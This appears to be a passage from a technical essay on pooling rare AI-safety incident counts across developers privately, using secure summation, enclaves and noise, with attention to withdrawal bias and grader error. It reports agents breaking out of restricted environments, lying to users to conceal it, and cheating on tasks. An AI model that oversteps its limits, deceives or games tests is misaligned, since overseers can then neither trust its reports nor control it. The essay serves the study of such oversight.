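METR allowed any company to leave the pilot silently until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could have read METR's findings about it and then left. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four that stayed had started the pilot.

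METR (2026) makes a similar point about its ordinary confidentiality rules, noting that someone can easily break them by accident by confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a denial also reveals information.

If the developer with four events leaves the five-developer example, the raw rate falls from 5 to 1.25 per 100,000. No combination rule can detect the omission from the remaining summaries, because counts of 0, 0, 0 and 1 look normal.

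The exit also removes the evidence that the developers differ. With all five counts, the hierarchical model favoured a relative spread of about 2 over a common rate by a factor of 8.8. With only one event, that factor is exactly 1 for every spread, because a single event must occur at one of the developers whether or not their rates differ.

| What the coordinator knows | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
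| All five results | 6.0 | 2.2 to 11.7 |
| Four results, and nothing about a fifth developer | 2.5 | 0.3 to 7.0 |
| Four results, and that a fifth developer left because it had at least two events | 4.3 | 1.2 to 9.6 |

*Per 100,000 runs, assuming a common rate and a uniform prior.*

For the last row, the coordinator replaces the missing developer's likelihood with the probability of seeing two or more events in n = 20,000 runs:

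1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ − nθ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹

This recovers about half of what was lost, but it depends on knowing why the developer left. If the company's lawyers had withdrawn the company before seeing any results, the exit would contain no information about the event rate and the second row would be right.

Recruiting more developers does not help if they all follow the same rule. Suppose each developer does 20,000 runs, the true rate is 5 per 100,000 everywhere, and any developer with two or more events leaves. About 26% would leave, and the rest would average 2.5 per 100,000 however many had joined. Since each remaining developer has at most one event, the pooled raw rate could never exceed 5 per 100,000, even if the models were far more dangerous. Dropping the developers with zero events would instead keep the pooled rate from ever falling below 5 per 100,000.

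The simplest remedy is to let developers leave only before anyone runs the tests, and to publish the list of those that committed. Some companies might then refuse to join, which is presumably why METR let developers leave silently in its pilot. But an open refusal does less harm than a hidden withdrawal, because readers can see who is missing. Secure computation can't recover the missing counts, since it only hides submitted counts from the coordinator.

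### Developers that never join

Many developers publish no safety results to pool. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

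A coordinator relying on published results would therefore have nothing usable for more than 96% of these releases. It would not know whether the missing models were worse, about the same or untested. The count goes back to 2021, so it may understate how much these companies publish now.

The cheating rates from Gray Swan's tests only partly support the idea that the developers who stay away have the most to hide. xAI did not take part in METR's pilot, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs. But the highest rate of those listed earlier, 62.8%, was for a model from Google, which did take part. A coordinator therefore can't simply apply a standard correction for absent developers, and should state which companies its estimate covers.

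### Same model, same benchmark, different scores

Even when everyone takes part, two teams can measure different things without realizing it. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore governments' AI safety institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores.

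| Institute | School maths (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | Prompting for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

*Percentages. The maths scores measure exact matches, and the reading scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.*

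On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The difference came from how the software extracted answers from the model's output and how long it allowed those answers to be. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the US score.

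Singapore's correction of 6.3 percentage points equals 6,300 per 100,000, about a thousand times the merged event rate in the five-developer example. Similar software faults might distort a count of rare harms much less, but an error a thousandth as large would still be about the size of that rate.

The teams found the fault by sharing code and output logs and reading the transcripts together. AI developers can't do that with private transcripts, but they could each run their full testing software on the same open model with the same public prompts and compare those transcripts. Any large disagreement would come from the testing, not the model.

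The gap on the reading test arose because the US team had put more work into its prompts. Singapore AISI's view is that the right amount of such work depends on the purpose of the test. Developers face the same choice when they test for harmful behaviour. A developer that works hard to provoke a failure will record a higher rate than one that replays ordinary conversations. Both rates can be correct, but multiplying their likelihoods would not give an estimate of either one.

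UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the institutes' network agree that evaluators should specify in advance what a test is for, document their choices and include estimates of uncertainty. They have not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be. For pooling, the template should probably be quite rigid, because a coordinator that receives only a curve has no other way to check whether two tests match.

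Testing agents involves many more choices. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the network's third exercise, in which one strand tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then assessed it with the judges' verdicts available for reference. That saves work, but if a judge's verdict sways the annotator, they will agree too often and the judge will look more accurate than it is. Annotators who can't see the verdicts would give a better measure of the judge's errors.

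The Singapore and Korean institutes ran a newer test in 2026, covering 12 routine tasks such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) combines the scenarios, tools, scoring criteria and agent software each side had developed. It divides data leaks into five categories. One concerns whether an agent recognizes that data such as passwords are sensitive, and another whether it considers who will receive the data.

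These distinctions would affect a pooled count. Suppose an agent sends a salary list to the right manager but also copies an outside supplier. A developer that checks only whether the manager received the file would record a success, while one that checks every recipient would record an event. If each developer reported its counts by category, the coordinator could at least pool counts within the same category.

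### Where to draw the line

METR graded the incidents in its assessment on two scales, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). *Overreach* is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. *Deceptiveness* covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to a user about the breakout.

A scale is more informative than a yes or no, but an event rate requires a cut-off. Suppose the developer with four events counted every case of overreach, while the other four developers counted only cases that the agent also concealed. If the agent had concealed just one of those four events, applying the stricter rule to all five developers would give counts of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The raw merged rate would fall from 5 to 2 per 100,000, and the apparent difference between the last two developers would disappear.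 Developers could avoid this problem by reporting a count at each of several agreed cut-offs, which adds only a few numbers.

Developers must also report how many runs they searched. METR collected its incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies and its own tests. These incidents can show what agents are capable of, but not how often such events occur, because nobody knows how many runs had none. A company that searched its records more thoroughly would also seem to have more dangerous agents.

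### One true event and ten false ones

Suppose 100,000 runs contain one true event, and the grader flags it but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs. That adds about ten false events, so the recorded rate is about 11 per 100,000 instead of 1.

If the grader catches a share c of true events and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, the recorded rate is

cθ + f(1 − θ)

A developer that knew f exactly could subtract the expected ten false flags, but the actual number varies by chance. Even with a perfect catch rate, 11 flags would give a 95% upper bound of about 9.0 per 100,000 under a uniform prior. With a grader that raised no false flags, the developer would have recorded one event, and the bound would have been 4.7.

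In practice, f is also uncertain, and measuring such a small rate would take hundreds of thousands of runs already known to be harmless.

Reading the 11 flagged transcripts is much easier. The developer can do this privately and count only the events it confirms, so false flags are manageable if someone checks them. Missed events are harder to find because they are among almost 100,000 unflagged runs. If a reviewer read 3,000 of these and found nothing, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 100 missed events per 100,000 runs.

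Planting known failures among the transcripts is a better way to measure how often the grader misses them. If the grader caught 16 of 20, the developer could include a catch rate of about 80%, and the uncertainty in that rate, in its likelihood, which would suitably widen the curve it sent. This method works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure for a behaviour that almost never occurs.

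Without these checks, grader error alone could explain the whole five-developer example. A shared grader that wrongly flags 1 run in 20,000 would produce five events on average in 100,000 runs, even if every model were perfectly safe. If only the last developer's grader made false flags, at a rate of 1 in 5,000, it would produce four events on average, and the hierarchical model would estimate a higher risk for that developer's AI model.

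### What cross-testing can separate

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the findings. The institutes had different teams test the same model on the same benchmark. Here each company used its own tests on the other's models, so a difference between the two sets of findings could come from the models or from the tests. Running both companies' tests on both companies' models would make it possible to separate the two effects.

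Suppose company A's model has a true event rate of 10 per 100,000 and company B's has a rate of 20. A's grader catches 80% of events and B's catches 40%.

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's grader | 8 | 16 |
| B's grader | 4 | 8 |

*Invented recorded rates per 100,000 runs.*

If each company tested only its own model, both would report 8 and the models would look equally safe. In the table, each row shows that B's model is twice as risky, and each column shows that A's grader catches twice as many events. The table alone can't determine the true rates, because halving both catch rates and doubling both event rates would leave every number unchanged. Testing the graders on planted failures would measure their catch rates.

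With 20,000 runs per cell, the expected counts here would be 0.8 to 3.2, far too few to estimate the ratios. The companies would have to calibrate their graders on more common events and hope that the calibration also holds for rare harms. Cross-testing also leaves out unreleased models, unless the companies give each other access.

Private cooperation may not go much further soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing detailed information, and that sharing evidence privately between AI companies has proved very difficult. Cotra favours publishing far more evidence, partly so that outside scientists can check the evaluators' work. Pooled curves would give those scientists more to check than a single verdict on the industry, but less than transcripts would.

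### The missing direct test

No published study has pooled local posteriors from several AI developers' own data, although the medical studies show that the mathematics works and the institutes' exercises show that teams can run a joint test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan for industry-wide risk assessments, but the resulting pilot did not combine posteriors.

METR may be in the best position to try this method. It has tested internal models from four companies, and its rules already allow only the researchers evaluating a model to see that model's outputs. Each team could send its posterior curve to a colleague acting as coordinator. Someone allowed to see all four sets of transcripts could then analyze the combined data for comparison. Cheating on METR's own tasks would be a suitable event because METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when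 facing hard tasks. This would test the method under real confidentiality rules, but not on rare events.

A test on rare events could use open models, whose transcripts the teams could share afterwards:

1. Five teams agree on the event, the prompts, the grader and the prior, and publish them before the first run.
2. Each team runs a different model 200,000 times. One of the models has an added fault that triggers at random at a known rate, such as 20 per 100,000.
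3. The teams repeatedly draw 20,000 runs each from their own results and send the coordinator a likelihood curve for each draw.
4. The coordinator combines the curves, using both the common-rate and the hierarchical model.
5. The teams then open their transcripts, and an independent analyst runs the merged analysis on the same draws.

With 100 rounds, the share of 95% intervals that contain the right answer would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because the rounds would reuse some of the same runs. In some rounds, the worst result should be left out without the coordinator's knowledge, and in others, one team should be given a faulty grader.

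The known fault would help the teams trace the source of any failure. If the pooled estimate for that model missed the known rate but the merged analysis did not, the error would lie in the summaries or in how the coordinator combined them. If both missed it, a better way of combining summaries would not help, and the teams would need to check their grader, their statistical model or the missing results.

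## Computing the merged result without revealing the data

Teams testing open models can finish by comparing their transcripts, but developers pooling results from private models can't, and some may not want rivals to learn even how many events they saw. For simple counts, sending a posterior instead of the counts does not keep them private, even though the posterior contains no prompts or answers.

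### What a posterior reveals

Subtracting the known prior, Beta(1, 1), from the last developer's posterior, Beta(5, 19,997), leaves 4 events and 19,996 clean runs. Cruder summaries barely protect the data. If the coordinator knows there were 20,000 runs, it can recover the event count from the posterior mean, because 3, 4 and 5 events give means of 20, 25 and 30 per 100,000. Even without knowing the number of runs, the coordinator could identify the count from 1,000 random draws about 98% of the time. A likelihood curve also reveals the count, because it peaks at the number of events divided by the number of runs.

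The developer could keep its prior secret, but the coordinator needs the prior to avoid counting it once per developer. A local analysis that allows for grader errors or repeated prompts makes the exact count harder to infer, but the posterior curve would still show roughly how risky the model is, which is probably what the developer most wants to hide.

### Adding up hidden counts

Under the common-rate model, the coordinator needs only the total number of events and the total number of runs. *Secure summation* lets a group calculate a total without anyone revealing their own number.

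Each pair of developers privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 999, called a mask. One adds the mask to its event count and the other subtracts it. Each developer therefore applies four masks, one for each of the others, and keeps only the last three digits of the result, wrapping around so that −1 becomes 999.

| Developer | Events | Combined masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 417 | 417 |
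| B | 0 | 902 | 902 |
| C | 0 | 268 | 268 |
| D | 1 | 655 | 656 |
| E | 4 | 758 | 762 |
| Total | 5 | 3,000 | 3,005 |

The coordinator adds the submitted numbers to get 3,005 and keeps the last three digits, which give a total of 5 events. The masks cancel because one developer added each mask and another subtracted it. Whatever a developer's true count, its submission is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so the coordinator learns nothing from a single submission. The developers can total their runs in the same way, using longer masks. With 5 events in 100,000 runs, the coordinator gets the exact merged posterior, Beta(6, 99,996).

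The same method works for whole likelihood curves, because merging them under a common rate only requires adding their logarithms at each grid point. Developers with complicated local analyses could round the logarithm at each of the 1,000 grid points to the nearest thousandth and mask each rounded value.

If the coordinator conspired with developers A, B and C, it would learn only that D and E had five events between them. It could work out E's count only if D joined too. But developers can still learn about each other from the total. E can subtract its own four events and learn that the other four developers had only one between them. If the total were zero, everyone would know that no developer had any events.

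Changing the group is riskier. If the coordinator calculated one total for all five developers and another without E, the difference would be E's count. The count of a developer that joined late would leak in the same way, so the group should settle its membership before calculating anything.

The masks also fail to cancel if a developer drops out after the others have submitted. Five companies could start again with new masks, but dropouts are a serious problem for systems that collect data from phones, which often go offline. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that avoids the problem by letting each phone send a single encrypted message. The server adds up the messages while they are still encrypted, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total.

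### What a total hides

The coordinator cannot tell from a total of five events whether the developers' rates differ. The counts could have been 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, or one developer could have seen all five events. Compared with a common rate, a hierarchical model with a relative spread of 2 would make the even counts 67 times less probable and five events at one developer 149 times more probable. The coordinator would see the same total in both cases and publish the same 6.0 per 100,000.

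The developers could recover most of this information with one more masked sum. If each also submitted the square of its count, the squares would sum to 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 16 = 17. The only five counts that sum to 5 and whose squares sum to 17 are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The coordinator would then know the counts, but not which developer had which, and could use them to estimate the average rate and the spread. Each developer could privately combine those estimates with its own count to estimate its own rate.

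This works well because the counts are tiny and the tests are the same size. It would not help the coordinator find prompts that several developers used, because that requires comparing the prompts themselves.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* can run more complicated analyses on private data. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organizations can use one together, and the same steps would work for five developers:

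1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. It also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One party rents a machine with such a chip and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything in the enclave's memory. The party that rented the machine can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
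3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a fingerprint of it. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints, a step known as *attestation*.
4. Each developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the code it expects. If they match, it sends its data through an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.
5. Once every developer has approved the code, the enclave runs it, sends the agreed outputs to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

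A fingerprint is useful only if someone can connect it to readable code. Otherwise it shows that the software has not changed, but not what the software does. The developers must therefore be able to rebuild the program from its public source and get the same fingerprint.

Five developers could send their transcripts to an enclave that looked for shared prompts, applied one grader to everything and fitted a hierarchical model. Each developer would receive the industry average and its own estimate. This would run the merged analysis directly, with no need for an approximation. But the transcripts would have to leave the developers' systems in encrypted form, and some promises to users may rule that out.

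### Testing Gemini without seeing it

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast model that was by then far from Google's strongest. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously, either outside testers had to give Google their questions, which might then leak into training data and inflate later scores, or Google had to give the testers its model.

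The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran separate tests. AVERI used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

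The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software used to submit and approve code. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. The enclave generated Gemini's answers to the prompts. AVERI then decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. The pilot demonstrates the method, but Trask and colleagues publish no scores and do not state how many prompts they used, so readers cannot tell from it how often Gemini misbehaves. Neither test combined results from several developers.

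In an earlier trial in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used only public stand-ins, running GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a public biology data set. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

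Legal agreements and the review of one another's code were still the bottleneck for the partners in 2026. The enclave hardware slows computation by less than 5%. Pooling counts should require less legal work and review, since the program could be a page long and would contain no trade secrets.

### What the parties must still trust

The Gemini pilot did not fully follow its design, and the shortfalls mostly affected the testers. The design lets a company hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to fit this rule was too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would run without AVERI being able to inspect it or check it against the list.

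The testers could not independently rebuild Google's enclave operating system either, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify it, so the testers had to place more trust in Google, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the prompts secret probably depended much more on trusting Google than the term "double-blind" suggests. Five competing developers would do better to use a cloud that none of them owns and have an independent party verify the attestation.

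Even an ideal enclave depends on its manufacturer. An attacker could forge an attestation if the secret numbers leaked from a chip or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer's version. Users must therefore assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company will not work together against them.

Software mistakes are a more common risk. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that Meta built to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking its fingerprints, so a malicious insider could have used those settings to run spying software and the attestation would still have looked valid. Meta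 fixed all the serious problems before launch, and Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the basic idea of enclaves. But a pooling project is likely to have far fewer engineers for this work than Meta had.

Attackers can also sometimes infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding such weaknesses, so Google's phone system adds up encrypted messages inside an enclave and decrypts only the total. Someone who broke into the enclave would still not see individual data. This seems a sensible model for developers that only want to pool counts. Secure summation would hide each developer's counts, and an enclave would let developers check that the coordinator was running the agreed program.

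### Noise and small counts

Secure summation and enclaves control who sees the inputs, but a published output can still reveal information about them. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise, and smaller values of its parameter, ε, give more privacy. In the version that suits event counts, adding or removing one event can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1.

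For a count, the usual choice is *Laplace noise*, whose probability of taking a value near z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 events at ε = 1. If each of the five developers adds its own noise before sending its count, the variances add, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √5 × 1.4, or about 3.2. The true total is only 5, so there is about a 6% chance that the noisy total would be zero or negative.

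A coordinator that knows how much noise the developers added can account for it. Suppose the noisy total is 5.

| How the total was protected | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 6.0 | 2.2 to 11.7 |
| Noise added once, to the total | 6.0 | 1.6 to 12.5 |
| Noise added separately by each developer | 6.3 | 0.6 to 15.1 |

*Per 100,000 runs, with ε = 1, a common rate and a uniform prior.*

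Adding the noise once does little harm, because the number of events already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2. But the noise must be added before anyone sees the exact total. An enclave could do this, or each developer could add a small share of the noise before masking its count, with the shares designed to sum to a single draw of Laplace noise. Noise also matters less as counts grow. With ten times as many runs and 50 events, even separate noise from each developer would raise the standard deviation of the total only from 7.1 to 7.7.

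The more serious problem is that ε = 1 hides only whether any single event happened, while a developer wants to hide its whole count. Protecting single events makes sense when each one is a patient's illness. But the difference between zero events and four can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55, which gives little privacy. Hiding a difference of four events at the original strength would take four times as much noise. Even if the group added that noise only once, its standard deviation would be 5.7, which is more than the total being measured.

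Repeated releases weaken the protection further. If the group published four noisy totals from the same data, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee would weaken to ε = 4, because anyone could remove much of the noise by averaging the totals. Differential privacy therefore seems poorly suited to the rarest harms, unless the developers only need to protect individual events or can run far larger tests.

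### False and missing inputs

None of these tools can verify that a developer submitted its true results. If the last developer entered zero instead of four, the merged mean would fall from 6.0 to 2.0 per 100,000, and the top of the 95% interval would be 5.6, below the correct mean. The masks would still cancel, and an enclave would still correctly certify that it had run the agreed program on the false number.

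Secrecy makes some errors harder to catch. A coordinator that could see individual counts might question a suspicious one, but if the counts were masked, it could not tell which developer had submitted that count. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden count lies between 0 and 20,000, but not that the developer reported it truthfully. They also can't reveal that a developer left out some of its runs or withdrew without outsiders knowing, as METR's pilot allowed.

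OpenMined faced the problem of verifying a test on private data when an outside evaluator searched a private set of training documents held by the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI approved the search code, ran it on its own systems and checked the results before releasing them. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* lists assuring the evaluator that the test ran as specified and on the promised data as remaining work. Attestation can now show that the test ran as specified, but not that it used the promised data.

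A double-blind evaluation partly solves this problem by producing the results inside the enclave instead of accepting them from the developer. Each developer could load its model, and an outside evaluator could supply the same private prompts and grader for all of them. The enclave would count the events and pass the counts directly to the pooled analysis, so no developer could secretly leave out a bad run. An automatic grader would have to grade most of the answers, since AVERI's staff could not realistically read 100,000 of them.

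This would not capture failures that appear only in real conversations, which remain private. It would also be harder with the largest models, which need clusters of connected processors. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their system to these clusters next. Even then, a developer could load a safer version of its model than the one its customers use. The enclave could publish a fingerprint of the weights it tested, but someone would still have to check that it matched the model customers use.
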